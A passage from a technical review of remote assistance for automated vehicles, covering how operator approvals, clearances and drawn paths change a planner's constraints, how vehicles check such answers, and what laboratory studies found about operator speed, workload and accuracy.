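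The label should also expire. Brecht and colleagues leave the right duration for further research, and no fixed number of seconds would suit every case. A sensible rule would be to end the label when the vehicle has passed the object, or earlier if the object moves, changes size or turns out to have another object behind it. If the label ended early, the vehicle would stop and send a new request. This would cause some unnecessary stops on windy days, but the vehicle would no longer depend on an operator noticing every change.

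Low speed gives the operator and the vehicle more time to react and makes any impact less severe. How much this helps depends on what is in the way, since pushing an empty box at walking pace does little harm but driving over a person at that speed can kill them.

An independent collision sensor would provide a check that the operator's label cannot switch off. It has to measure something different from what triggered the stop, or the vehicle will stop for the same bag again. Radar can see through steam that interferes with lidar, and a pressure-sensitive bumper could let a bag pass but stop the vehicle on contact with something firm. Kerbl and colleagues' software includes a safety module that can restrict commands or trigger a safe stop. They also intended it to check commands to the automation, but had not yet used it for this. As they describe it, the module checks the state of the system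 and its connection, so it could block a label sent over a failing network but could not detect that the label is wrong.

None of these measures is good enough if the dark shape on the road could be a person under a blanket. A bumper would detect the person only on contact, and a label that expires after the vehicle has passed would expire too late. The operator should answer "can't tell", and the vehicle should stay where it is until somebody can take a closer look.

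## How the vehicle turns an answer into driving

When an operator clicks "approve", the answer goes to the planner, the software that works out where the vehicle should be at each moment of the next few seconds. Zoox's job advertisement *Senior/Staff Motion Planning Engineer, Teleguidance* calls such guidance "human sensor" data, which the company's software uses in real time to plan a way forward. Like a radar reading, an answer can be late or wrong. But an answer can also permit the vehicle to cross a solid line, which a radar reading cannot do, so the planner has to treat some answers differently from sensor data.

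### The planner in one formula

Planners differ a good deal in how they work, but one formula describes what most of them compute:

*minimise J(τ), subject to τ ∈ D, τ ∈ C and τ ∈ R*

The symbol *τ* stands for a trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to each point. *J* is its cost, a number that rises with delay, hard braking and anything else the designers want to discourage. The symbol ∈ means "belongs to", and the three sets are limits:

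- *D*, for dynamics, contains the trajectories that the vehicle can physically drive, given its turning circle, its brakes and the grip of its tyres.
- *C*, for collision, contains those that keep clear of every detected object, wherever the software expects the object to move.
- *R*, for rules, contains those that obey traffic law and stay within the operational design domain.

The planner picks the trajectory with the lowest penalty among those that belong to all three sets. For the shuttle behind the van, standing still belongs to all three. Driving round the van belongs to *D*, and to *C* whenever the oncoming lane is free, but not to *R*, because of the solid line. The shuttle therefore waits, however heavily its designers have penalised delay.

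*aUToPath* (2025) presents a planner for city streets that follows this pattern. Its final module looks for the best trajectory that fits a model of the car's motion and stays between the two edges of a corridor. A safety buffer runs along each edge, and the module penalises trajectories that enter it but does not rule them out. At every step the module computes a whole sequence of driving commands, carries out only the first and then computes again. Even after an operator has approved a manoeuvre, a vehicle with such a planner is therefore never committed to all of it at once.

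The buffer also shows how a cost differs from a limit. Other costs can outweigh an operator's answer that changes only a cost, but an answer that relaxes a limit lets the planner choose trajectories it previously had to reject regardless of their cost.

Some newer vehicles generate trajectories with a large trained network instead of searching for the minimum of a written formula. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a network and a separate onboard validation layer that verifies its trajectories. The formula still usefully describes these vehicles because the validation layer still has to apply limits.

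### What each answer changes

| Operator's answer | What changes in the formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The planner keeps only trajectories that match the chosen candidate | "Overtake" rather than "wait" |
| Clearance | *R* loses one rule, in one place and for a limited time | The solid line beside the van |
| Classification | The objects used to work out *C* change | The plastic bag no longer counts as an obstacle |
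| Waypoints | *J* gains a penalty for straying from a reference path | Points leading round a fallen tree |
| Drawn path with speeds | The reference replaces most of the planning | A path through road works |

Approving a lawful manoeuvre is the mildest of these changes, because the candidate already met every limit when the vehicle proposed it.

A clearance should cover only the manoeuvre it is meant to allow. The shuttle needs to cross the solid line once, from a few metres behind the van to a few metres beyond it. If the software switched off its rule about solid lines entirely, the planner might also cut the next bend to save time. Majstorović and Diermeyer's software restores the original map when the remote assistance ends. For the shuttle, restoring the rule as soon as the vehicle is back in its lane would be safer, because the operator may stay connected after that.

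*When Stopping Fails* (2026), a paper on driverless vehicles that stop where they cause trouble, argues that guidance needs a formal structure so that vehicles can interpret it safely and without ambiguity. Two people looking at the same van would understand "OK, go round him", but a vehicle needs something closer to "In reply to request 4127, overtake the white van. The solid line may be crossed between these two points. Valid for 60 seconds, provided that the van does not move." The operator should not have to type this. The software can fill in the details from the request, but the screen should show them because the operator is approving them too.

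According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), an agent can indicate that a lane is closed, ask the vehicle to use a particular lane, or propose a path for it to consider. In one example, a vehicle and a truck meet in a blocked, narrow street. Waymo's vehicles do not normally drive across private driveways, but the agent's guidance lets this one use a driveway to make way for the truck. The agent has both suggested a path and relaxed a limit, though the two may look like a single action on the screen.

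### From the answer to the end of the manoeuvre

The vehicle should take an answer through eight steps. The companies describe several of them, though none publishes the whole chain.

1. **Authenticate.** The vehicle confirms that the answer comes from its own control centre and from somebody entitled to give it. May Mobility requires the computers at both ends to identify themselves with digital certificates. Waymo gives each agent's account access only to the functions that the agent has qualified to use.
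2. **Check the age.** The vehicle discards an answer that has expired.
3. **Compare with the present scene.** The vehicle checks that the van is still where it was and that nothing relevant has appeared since the request.
4. **Validate.** The planner applies the change and computes again. If no trajectory satisfies the remaining limits, the vehicle stays where it is.
5. **Execute.** The vehicle sets off when its own conditions are met, which may be some time after the answer arrives.
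6. **Watch.** The software keeps checking the facts on which the permission depends, as well as looking out for collisions.
7. **Abort.** If one of those facts changes, the vehicle breaks off the manoeuvre in a way that suits its position.
8. **End the permission.** The original rules, objects and map apply again.

Each answer should carry the time of the last image the operator had seen when they made the decision. If the vehicle instead measures the answer's age from the operator's click, an answer may appear to be 0.2 seconds old when it is based on an image the operator looked at 20 seconds earlier. Software cannot detect exactly when a person last looked properly, but it can record when it displayed each image and when the operator opened the request.

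Designers must also decide which differences between the scenes should cancel an answer. A pedestrian walking along the far pavement does not affect the permission, but the van's brake lights going out may matter a great deal. If every small change cancelled an answer, a shuttle in a busy street would never get one it could use. Linking the permission to a few named facts, such as the van's position, avoids this.

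Majstorović and Diermeyer let the vehicle start a minimal risk manoeuvre at any point and then request help again. This is the right principle, but the best way to abort depends on how far the vehicle has got. A shuttle that has not yet crossed the line can stop where it is, but one that stops beside the van would be left standing in the oncoming lane.

Brettin and colleagues warn that stopping is not always safe. In an earlier study, several of them simulated a remotely driven vehicle that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the vehicle braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted, and concluded that this fallback can be unsafe. Before it sets off, the shuttle therefore needs a plan for leaving the oncoming lane from every point along the way.

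### Passing the van

Suppose the shuttle has to cover 30 metres in the oncoming lane at 15 kilometres per hour, or about 4.2 metres per second. That takes 7.2 seconds, so with a safety margin of two seconds the lane has to stay free for 9.2 seconds. An oncoming car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 128 metres in that time, so it must be at least that far beyond the point where the shuttle returns to its own lane. That is about 158 metres from where the shuttle is standing.

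Suppose the operator looks at the road once, takes 20 seconds to answer and sends the command "go now". During those 20 seconds, the oncoming car travels about 278 metres. The command is safe only if the road was empty for 278 + 128 = 406 metres beyond the end of the manoeuvre when the operator looked. Few city streets offer a view that long, and a camera behind a van cannot see that far.

Looking again just before clicking would help, but the operator would still have to judge a distant car's speed on a screen. The ADS is much better placed to do this because it measures distances directly and has no network delay. The operator's answer should therefore permit the vehicle to go when the ADS detects that the way is clear.

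The vehicle can also calculate the size of the gap more accurately than an operator could. The 7.2 seconds applies if the shuttle is already moving at 15 kilometres per hour. If it accelerates from a standstill at 1 m/s², it needs about two seconds more, which increases the required distance from 128 to about 157 metres. If the oncoming car is travelling at 70 kilometres per hour instead of 50, the required distance is 179 metres even without the extra time for accelerating. The shuttle can measure the speed of a car it has detected, but for a car hidden round a bend it has to use an assumed speed.

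However, if the van or a bend limits the shuttle's view to 100 metres beyond the end of the manoeuvre, the shuttle cannot confirm a gap of 128 metres. It might edge towards the line to see further. If that doesn't help, it should alert the operator, who may decide to reroute it. Without that alert, the operator would think the problem was solved while the shuttle stayed behind the van.

The permission also has to last long enough for a gap in oncoming traffic to appear. Suppose the shuttle needs 12 seconds without an oncoming car, and cars arrive at random. If one arrives every 10 seconds on average, the shuttle will wait about 11 seconds for a suitable gap. If one arrives every 4 seconds, the average wait rises to about 64 seconds. A 30-second permission would usually be long enough in the lighter traffic, but in the heavier traffic it would often expire and lead to another request. A longer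 permission is reasonable there as long as the vehicle keeps checking that the van has not moved.

Some companies have let the operator include such conditions in the answer. *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (Wolf, Taupitz and Diermeyer, 2024) reviews earlier interfaces, including one from the robotaxi company Cruise. The operator could set a path and tell the vehicle not to follow it until nearby objects had cleared or a traffic light had turned green.

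### Following points and following a drawn path

An operator may click a series of points on a map in both waypoint guidance and trajectory guidance, and the two can look almost the same on the screen. They differ in what the vehicle does with the points. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) propose to separate remote assistance from remote driving by how the vehicle's software processes what the control centre sends, so an operator using a mouse can count as driving remotely.

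In waypoint guidance, software fits a path to the points and the vehicle's own planner uses it as a reference. As Majstorović and colleagues explain in their survey, the planner also takes the surroundings into account, so the vehicle may depart from the path to some extent. In terms of the formula, the cost becomes

*J(τ) + w · (distance between τ and the reference)*

where the weight *w* determines how closely the vehicle follows the operator's path. A low weight lets it move over for a cyclist, but might also let it drift back towards the route the operator wanted it to avoid. One of the systems in the survey creates a corridor along the points and lets the vehicle plan freely inside it. The corridor is a limit, so the vehicle cannot trade it against a smoother ride.

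In trajectory guidance, the vehicle follows the path it receives rather than planning its own. Majstorovic, Hoffmann and Diermeyer built such a system for driverless prototypes (*Trajectory Guidance*, 2024). The operator clicks points as far as the goal. Software joins them with a smooth curve and calculates a speed for each part of it, within limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes). The vehicle checks that the data are intact and that the trajectory is feasible and safe. If the check succeeds, the operator reviews the trajectory again, because the traffic may have changed, and approves or rejects it. The vehicle follows an approved trajectory to its end and stops.

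| | Waypoint guidance | Trajectory guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The vehicle chooses it | It comes with the path |
| The vehicle's check | Can it plan a safe trajectory near the points? | Is this exact trajectory intact, feasible and safe? |
| A box falls onto the path | The vehicle goes round it or stops | The vehicle makes an emergency stop |
| Watching the road | The ADS | The operator, with automatic emergency stops as a backup |

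In trajectory guidance, the operator draws a path and is responsible for safety while the vehicle is moving, so they cannot turn to the next request during that time. An operator who sets waypoints instead may be able to.

Majstorovic, Hoffmann and Diermeyer tested their system on a track in Aldenhoven, Germany, where one experienced operator guided a driverless taxi with passengers past a mock construction site. In the seven runs with trajectory guidance, the operator needed six or seven points for about 60 metres, and the taxi drove at no more than 5 kilometres per hour. The drawn paths stayed further from obstacles than the paths the same operator drove with a steering wheel in seven other runs. The researchers attribute this to the operator's limited view of the more distant surroundings, which encouraged caution. Because the test used only one operator and one site, it shows that the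 conversion works, but not how well other people would draw paths.

The emergency stop began about 70 milliseconds after the operator pressed the button, and the vehicle treated the connection as lost after 80 milliseconds. At 5 kilometres per hour, the taxi moves only 11 centimetres in 80 milliseconds. However, the track had its own private mobile network. On a public network, such a strict threshold could stop the vehicle for many brief, harmless interruptions.

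Checks can also begin before the operator sends anything. For a test with a miniature car, Wolf, Taupitz and Diermeyer designed a display that turns the path's centre line red where a bend is too tight for the vehicle to steer. The operator can also call up the route the vehicle would actually take, and so can spot an impossible path early, while it can still be corrected quickly by moving a point.

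In the research project 5GCroCo, which Wolf, Taupitz and Diermeyer also describe, the operator sets points on the video, the vehicle checks the resulting sections of path, and the operator releases them before the vehicle drives. This order is sensible because the operator can see the result of the vehicle's check on the screen when making the final decision. But it adds another delay, so the vehicle must check again when it sets off.

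### What the companies say about refusing advice

All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, according to his office. The companies' descriptions differ in detail.

Aurora makes the strictest promise. Interiano writes that the company's trucks act on a suggestion "only if and when" they can find a way to do so safely. The word "when" makes every suggestion a permission to go once the way is clear.

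May Mobility says in its reply to Markey that the ADS must validate and approve each suggestion, and can reject, adjust or delay it. Adjusting is useful when a path runs a little too close to a parked car. But if the vehicle changes the plan substantially, it does something the operator did not approve, so a large change should go back to the operator as a new proposal.

Waymo designs its vehicles to reject unsafe path suggestions, and says it confirms this behaviour in every software release. Its reply also cites a recording of a vehicle delaying a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. The recording is good evidence that the vehicle can delay a suggestion, at least for a hazard its sensors detect easily. Waymo adds that a vehicle may stop even after receiving guidance, if it determines that stopping is safest.

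Zoox says that its vehicles keep final control over their trajectory. Motional describes the timing most clearly. It says that the ADS evaluates its surroundings at the moment of execution and does not proceed if, for example, an object is in the planned path.

These statements describe the design, and none of the replies gives the number of refusals. That number would be informative if the companies also reported the reasons. If a vehicle refuses one suggestion in a thousand, its operators may be excellent or its check may be weak. A company could find out which by sending unsafe suggestions to vehicles in simulation and counting how many they accept.

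Markey's office doubts the companies' assurances because of Waymo's school bus incident. Most of the companies' examples of refusal involve something in the vehicle's way, but the cases in doubt involve interpreting a scene.

### What the vehicle cannot check

An ADS can check an answer against *D* and *C* fairly well. Its turning circle is known, and it can estimate the grip of its tyres and measure free space. These checks can be wrong, for example if wet leaves are more slippery than the software assumes, but they do not depend on the operator. If an operator draws a path through a wall, the vehicle can refuse it.

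The vehicle is less able to check answers about meaning, legality and intent. It may have requested help because it could not determine whether a police officer was waving it on, whether an exception was lawful or whether a van was about to move. If it could reliably check the answer, it would usually not have needed to ask. A promise that the vehicle will reject unsafe advice is therefore weakest for these questions, where it depends most on its operator.

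Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a more ambitious check, a validation layer that acts as a "hard backstop". This separate AI system compares every proposed trajectory with physical limits and traffic laws, so it can catch an operator's suggestion to drive the wrong way down a one-way street.

Clearances complicate this because they are meant to permit a trajectory that breaks a traffic rule. If the exception applies only to the planner, the validation layer will block the manoeuvre. If it applies to both, neither will stop a wrong clearance. Waymo does not explain how its layer handles this. A good solution would be to give the layer its own list of rules that no operator can lift, such as stopping for a school bus that is letting children off, though the vehicle would still have to recognise that the bus is doing so.

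Waymo also uses vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, to provide hints about scenes such as an officer directing traffic after a collision. The company considers them too slow for real-time control, but a stopped vehicle waiting for an operator has several seconds to spare. Such a model could compare the operator's answer with its own interpretation of the officer's gesture. This check would be most useful if the model played no part in the original request, and of little use if the model's uncertainty triggered it.

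An operator's answer is easier to check when the vehicle could have proceeded by itself and made the request only as a precaution, because the vehicle can compare that answer with its own. If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong. The cautious response is to do only what both answers allow, which often means waiting, and to request a second look.

Majstorović and Diermeyer make the vehicle responsible for the driving task and safety, and the operator for the legality of any exception. This works well if the van really is parked, but the operator has to judge that fact, and a wrong answer is dangerous as well as unlawful. The operator therefore has some responsibility for safety even though the system assigns it to the vehicle.

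In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Phil Koopman argues that supplying a single additional input can make someone a driver. He sees a case for saying that a Waymo vehicle drops to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it requests assistance. At that level, the system steers and controls the speed, but a person has to supervise it constantly. The argument is strong where the vehicle acts on the operator's judgement and cannot check it, because the operator is then helping to interpret the road. It is weaker as a description of the whole arrangement, because the operator is not expected to notice a cyclist and brake, and the vehicle must be able to stop safely without an answer.

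Designers can still make some wrong answers easier to catch by looking for consequences that a vehicle can measure. Suppose the operator says that the van is parked, when in fact it is the last vehicle in a queue. The answer is recent and authentic, the oncoming lane is free for 158 metres, and the tyres have plenty of grip, but another car is standing in front of the van, so the shuttle would have no space to return to. If the shuttle may cross the line only after its sensors have confirmed an empty space beyond the van, it will stay behind the queue even if it has not identified the queue. If the van hides that space from view, the shuttle should treat it as occupied.

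## What experiments show about speed, workload and accuracy

An operator who mistakes a queue for a parked van can defeat many of a shuttle's own checks, so it would be useful to know how often people make such mistakes. Most laboratory studies instead measured how long people took to answer, how hard the work felt and which way of answering they preferred. The results suggest that choosing from the software's options is quicker than drawing a path for the vehicle. Researchers seldom scored whether the answers were right, so the results are much less informative about accuracy.

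### How researchers measure the work

Measured response times depend on when the clock starts. Some studies start it when a request appears on the screen, and others when the operator accepts the request. Several seconds can pass between the two, before the operator has looked at the road.

Researchers usually measure workload with a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own performance, effort and frustration. A low overall score means the task felt easy, not that the person did it well. Someone who approved every proposal without looking would probably report a very low workload.

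Many researchers measure usability with the System Usability Scale (SUS), which turns people's agreement with ten statements, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", into a score from 0 to 100. In an earlier validation of the scale, "good" corresponded to about 73 and "excellent" to about 86. In the short User Experience Questionnaire (UEQ-S), people rate a system between opposed words, such as "obstructive" and "supportive".

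Situation awareness means noticing what is around the vehicle, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centered design and evaluation of a workplace for the remote assistance*, illustrate the three levels with a puddle that reflects nearby buildings. The operator has to notice the puddle, recognise the buildings in it as reflections and conclude that nothing is blocking the road. A common questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), calculates a score from people's own ratings:

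*awareness = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)*

An operator who was quite sure that the reflections were real obstacles could still get a high score, because nobody compares the ratings with the scene.

Researchers call a difference significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. In a small study, a real difference can easily fail to reach significance.

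### Labels, drawn paths and waypoints

Nick and colleagues timed three kinds of input at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology: labelling an obstacle, drawing a path round it and setting waypoints. The 18 participants, aged 19 to 35, each saw six scenes filmed from a car on a rainy day. They responded to each scene once with each method, answering 18 requests each. The researchers measured the time from accepting a request to submitting the answer.

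| | Perception modification | Trajectory guidance | Waypoint guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 28.1 s | 33.6 s | 36.3 s |
| Standard deviation of the times | 6.8 s | 13.5 s | 14.8 s |
| Workload (1 low, 21 high) | 4.98 | 6.91 | 6.21 |
| User experience (1 poor, 7 good) | 4.94 | 5.26 | 4.81 |

Setting waypoints took about eight seconds (29%) longer than labelling. The differences in time between methods were not statistically significant, but 18 participants are too few to tell whether this gap is real. Nick and colleagues calculate that further studies of this design should have at least 36 participants.

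In their results, overall workload was significantly lower for labelling than for either of the other methods, and drawing a path scored significantly higher on user experience than setting waypoints. This contradicts their abstract, which states that neither usability nor perceived workload differed significantly between the methods. They may have been thinking of the six separate workload ratings, since no two methods differed significantly on any of them. The overall score is the better guide here, and they also rely on it in their discussion.

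Labelling probably felt easier because tapping "static object" needs no precision. But a label also gives the vehicle less help than a drawn path, because a planner must still find a way round the obstacle. The Karlsruhe prototype had no planner.

Pressing one of three buttons takes a second or two, so people must have spent most of the 28 seconds watching the video and working out what was going on. A better pen or menu can do little to shorten that time.

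Participants answered faster as the session went on, partly because the scenes were repeated and, by the second block of requests, they already knew what was in each video. Nick and colleagues varied the order of the methods, so no method should have gained an unfair advantage, but the averages still combine first viewings with second and third ones. An operator in a control centre sees almost every scene for the first time. On first viewing, participants took longer over some videos, especially those with vulnerable road users such as pedestrians.

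Participants also rated how relevant each piece of information was. All 18 gave the front view the maximum rating of 7, while the mirrors averaged 5.0, the vehicle's speed 2.6, the map 1.7 and information about passengers 1.2. The low ratings apply more to this test than to the job, because the dashboard never changed and no scene involved a passenger's problem.

### Choosing a plan or drawing one

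In *Designing Remote Assistance Interfaces for Automated Vehicles*, Nick, Lamesic and Deml (2026) compared picking a plan that the system had generated with drawing a path oneself. The 35 participants had an average age of 24, and almost nine in ten were students. They worked through eight scenes with each method, all involving unclear perception or a blocked road.

On a poster about the same experiment, Nick and colleagues report a significant difference in speed between the two methods. People made their first input after 12.9 seconds on average and finished after 16.9 with one method, compared with 15.7 and 20.2 seconds with the other. The shorter times are probably for choosing a plan, because Nick and colleagues describe that method as potentially efficient and simpler to enter. Workload was practically the same for both methods (47.4 and 46.8 out of 100), and so was usability (114.5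 and 115.1 out of 150 on a modified scale).

The tests of speed were one-sided, so they could detect a difference in only one direction. On the more usual two-sided test, the difference in finishing time would still be significant (*p* of about 0.03), but the difference in time to first input would narrowly miss significance (about 0.054). The effect is therefore probably real, but three seconds is too small a difference for passengers on a stopped shuttle to notice.

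With both methods, about three quarters of the time passed before people touched anything. That phase also accounted for 2.8 of the 3.3 seconds saved. Perhaps the proposals helped people understand the scene sooner, or perhaps drawing takes some planning before the pen moves. People may also look less carefully when an answer is already on the screen. The first two explanations would be good reasons to use proposals and the third would be a warning, but the recorded times are consistent with all three. Nick and colleagues list decision quality as future work.

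### Up to four vehicles at once

*Introducing ROADS* reports the results most favourable to proposals. Its 23 participants, aged 18 to 28 and with no experience of remote control, guided simulated cars through road works on a fast three-lane road. One to four cars requested help at once, and the participant had 120 seconds to get them all through. Each participant handled every number of cars with each of three methods, for a total of 30 requests.

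| | Choosing a suggested path | Waypoint guidance | Trajectory guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (20-point scale, lower is better) | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Usability (SUS, 0–100) | 82.5 | 65.2 | 58.5 |
| Inputs needed per car at the starting zoom | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Order of preference | First | Second | Third |

Participants resolved the fewest requests when they had to draw, and the gap was much wider with four cars. Cars also waited longest with that method. Average workload rose from 5.5 with one request to 7.8 with two, 8.9 with three and 9.5 with four.

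Two statements about satisfaction in the paper need correcting. In the abstract, the researchers write that choosing a path led to "lower satisfaction", but lower scores on their scale mean greater satisfaction, so people were most satisfied with this method. They seem to have made the same mistake in concluding that participants were happiest with two simultaneous requests. The average score was −0.86 for one request and 0.47 for two, so people were less satisfied with two. That conclusion is therefore not a sound reason to give operators several vehicles at once.

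The experiment's design strongly favoured suggested paths. The car had to cover 600 metres and the screen showed only 200 of them, so three clicks were bound to be quicker than drawing ten lines. The researchers also acknowledge that their software always offered at least one correct path. They therefore recommend suggested paths as the default, with waypoints for cases where none of the suggestions works.

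Driving quality was measured by how far each car strayed from the middle of its lane. Adjusted for progress along the route, the total was 96 for suggested paths and about 130 for each of the other methods. But the software lays its suggested paths along the lane, so they stay near the middle whoever selects them. The result shows that the software drew paths closer to the middle than people did with a mouse, but it doesn't show whether people chose well among the suggestions.

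### Tests of a whole workplace

In *Teleoperation of Highly Automated Vehicles in Public Transport*, Kettwich, Schrank and Oehl (2021) tested a clickable prototype of a control-centre desk with video, maps, technical details, incoming requests and links to other staff. Twelve people worked through three scenarios. They found the work easy, rating workload between 3.5 and 6.0 on a scale to 21, and gave the prototype 5.5 out of 7 for usability. But their ratings of their own situation awareness averaged only 3.0 to 3.2, and were not significantly above the scale's midpoint of 3 in any scenario.

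The prototype included a window in which operators checked their assumptions before resolving a problem. Participants considered it useful (4.2 out of 5), but three of them suggested improving the checks before a clearance, for example by making them faster or letting users customise them. The wish for speed suggests that in daily use, an operator who has confirmed the same four assumptions thirty times in a shift may stop reading them.

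Schrank and colleagues turned the prototype into a full desk with seven screens and tested it on 34 people who had a driving licence and one of the engineering qualifications required for the German role of technical supervisor. Their average age was 26, and only four were women. They lacked the manufacturer's training that the law requires, so they resembled newly hired supervisors more than working ones.

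Each participant handled three simulated situations. In the first, a vehicle had stopped for the puddle with the reflected buildings, and the participant cleared it to drive on. The button was labelled "Give Clearance", although deciding that a puddle is harmless is closer to classifying an object. In the second, the participant set waypoints into the oncoming lane to pass a parked vehicle. In the third, a road was closed and the participant chose another route.

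Schrank and colleagues added a memory exercise to imitate a busy shift. A tablet read out a digit every five seconds, and the participant had to decide whether it matched the previous digit (in the 1-back version) or the one before that (in the 2-back version). The table gives the average time from accepting a request to resolving it.

| Task | No memory exercise | 1-back | 2-back |
|---|---|---|---|
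| Clear the way past the puddle | 33.4 s | 29.4 s | 34.0 s |
| Set waypoints round the parked vehicle | 50.8 s | 47.2 s | 54.3 s |
| Choose another route | 46.3 s | 45.3 s | 54.1 s |

Before that, people took about six or seven seconds to accept the request, whether or not they were remembering digits. When they were not, it therefore took about 40 seconds from the first notification to get the vehicle past the puddle and 58 seconds to get it past the parked vehicle. A minute is a long time for a shuttle to block a lane, although German law sets no time limit for these answers.

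Schrank and colleagues conclude that people needed more time as the mental load increased, but the figures only partly support this. Participants were about seven seconds slower with the harder exercise than with the easier one, but slightly faster with the easier exercise than with none. Practice probably explains the slightly faster times, because everyone did the tasks without the exercise first. It may also have hidden some of the slowing that the exercises caused.

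The ratings show a clearer effect. Average workload rose from 6.5 without the exercise to 8.7 and then 10.3, on the scale up to 21. Self-rated awareness fell from 7.6 to 7.1 and then 6.0, on a scale from −5 to 13. Under the heavier load, people took only a few seconds longer to finish their tasks but felt they understood the scenes less well, so an employer who looked only at handling times would miss most of the effect.

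Schrank and colleagues acknowledge that listening to digits is an artificial distraction. It also interferes less with watching a road than a second video would. They regard their results as a lower limit on the extra load and recommend not giving other jobs, such as talking to passengers, to an operator who is resolving a request.

A Swedish truck simulation by the research institute RISE and the manufacturer Scania, part of a project called HAVOC, came closer to fleet supervision. Fifteen people monitored ten automated trucks and had to help in five events, two of them by driving with a steering wheel and pedals. *Introducing ROADS* reports that participants said they lacked a view all round the truck and were unsure when the automation could take over again. The second complaint mostly concerns remote driving, because an operator who only approves manoeuvres never takes over the driving.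 It would still help such an operator to see on the screen when the manoeuvre is over.

### Which method suits which problem

None of these experiments compared all the ways of helping a vehicle. Brecht and colleagues came closest, but collected opinions instead of measurements. Eight experts watched simulated videos of five situations and ranked six concepts for each, with 1 as the best.

| Situation | Perception modification | Collaborative planning | Waypoint guidance | Trajectory guidance | Shared control | Direct control |
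|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False detection in a one-way street | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Unmapped road works | 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Badly parked car at a junction | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Parked vehicle beside a solid line | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Left turn through busy traffic | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

Collaborative planning was fairly dependable, while perception modification came either first or last. Collaborative planning ranked in the top two when the obstacle did not move, third for the road works and fourth for the left turn. Shared control, in which a person drives remotely while software prevents collisions, ranked first for both the road works and the left turn.

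The tie for the parked vehicle beside a solid line is odd, because correcting the automated vehicle's perception does not give it permission to cross the line. The experts may have imagined an operator marking the far side of the line as drivable, which would in effect be a clearance. Brecht and colleagues showed the concepts only schematically and note that the experts may have had different ideas of how each would work.

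From the discussion, Brecht and colleagues conclude that remote driving is the better choice when the scene keeps changing, the vehicle has to negotiate with other road users, or it would need several decisions in a row. They recommend equipping a control centre with shared control, collaborative planning and perception modification. A control centre without remote driving, as at most of the American companies, would lack the experts' first choice for two of the five situations, and its operators would have to reroute the vehicle, let it wait or send somebody out.

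Measurements support some of the experts' expectations. The experts ranked perception modification as the fastest and least mentally demanding concept, and the 18 people in Karlsruhe also found it less demanding. The experts ranked collaborative planning second for both speed and mental demand, and suggested paths did well in the simulated road works. Brecht and colleagues also mention Feiler's thesis, the only earlier comparison they found that involved any form of remote assistance. In it, correcting the vehicle's perception was less mentally demanding than driving the vehicle remotely.

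### Why the results disagree

Average times range from 17 seconds in the larger Karlsruhe study to more than 50 seconds at the seven-screen desk. Most of this difference probably comes from the equipment. Schrank and colleagues' participants set waypoints in several steps across a row of screens, while the Karlsruhe participants entered everything on one pen display. Comparing labelling times from one laboratory with waypoint times from another would therefore reveal little about either task.

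All of these times are longer than the "matter of seconds" that Waymo reports for its agents. Both can be correct, because Waymo's agents do the job every day and may often have simpler questions to answer, whereas the study participants had only just learned to use the equipment.

The studies disagree about waypoints and drawn paths. In Karlsruhe, people liked setting waypoints least, and Nick and colleagues conclude that designers should disregard the method. In the simulated road works, people preferred waypoints to drawing, found them less demanding and missed fewer requests with them. Differences between the tasks explain much of this. The Karlsruhe participants used a pen to draw one short line round one obstacle, a task well suited to drawing. The road works participants repeatedly dragged a mouse along 600 metres of road while the car was moving and, in most trials, other cars were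 waiting. The Karlsruhe result is more relevant to a stopped shuttle that has to pass a van, but neither study justifies abandoning either method.

Workload scores are even harder to compare across studies. As a percentage of each study's scale, drawing a path scored about 30% in the first Karlsruhe study and about 47% in the second. People rate a task against whatever else they have just done, so a score of "low" or "medium" means little by itself. A difference between two methods that the same people tried on the same day is much more informative.

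The participants were mostly in their twenties, and many were students. Those in the road-works study played video games for an average of 13 hours a week. Young volunteers like these may learn a new interface faster than a 50-year-old former bus driver would, but they have decades less experience of predicting what other road users will do. Their results could therefore understate how hard an interface is to use and overstate how hard traffic is to read. No study tested young volunteers and former professional drivers on the same task.

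Recorded video removes the part of the job that depends on timing. The film does not respond to participants' answers, so they never see a cyclist appear in the vehicle's path after they say "proceed", or the van drive off while they wait. Researchers use video because it makes it easy to give everyone the same scene. But it favours methods that produce a plan in one go, and it hides the problems caused by a plan that goes out of date. The road-works simulator had moving traffic, though the researchers left out network delay.

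Wrong answers had no consequences for anyone in these experiments. Schrank and colleagues asked their participants for a quick, smooth journey and reminded them of their responsibility for the passengers' safety, but an instruction cannot make people feel that a mistake could injure someone. Some participants may have clicked faster than they would have with passengers on board, while others may have taken more care because a researcher was watching, so it is hard to guess which way this biases the results. The experiments probably understate the effects of fatigue, however, because sessions lasted between about 45 minutes and two and a half hours and nobody had to answer a request at the end of a night shift.

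### Were the answers right?

Schrank and colleagues scored answers as right or wrong only in the memory exercise. Participants judged on average 29.7 of 30 digits correctly in the easier version and 28.3 in the harder one. The puddle on the road was harmless in every trial and the screen showed a suggestion to give clearance, so a participant who clicked the button without looking at the video would have been right every time and faster than everyone else.

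The other experiments have similar gaps. In the smaller Karlsruhe study, Nick and colleagues did not check whether people had chosen a suitable label. In the larger one, they measured speed and opinions. The road-works study recorded missed requests, which show whether a car got through. However, its software did not deliberately offer dangerous proposals that looked reasonable, so participants could not approve one. In Brecht and colleagues' study, experts ranked the risk from a mistaken input, but nobody made one.

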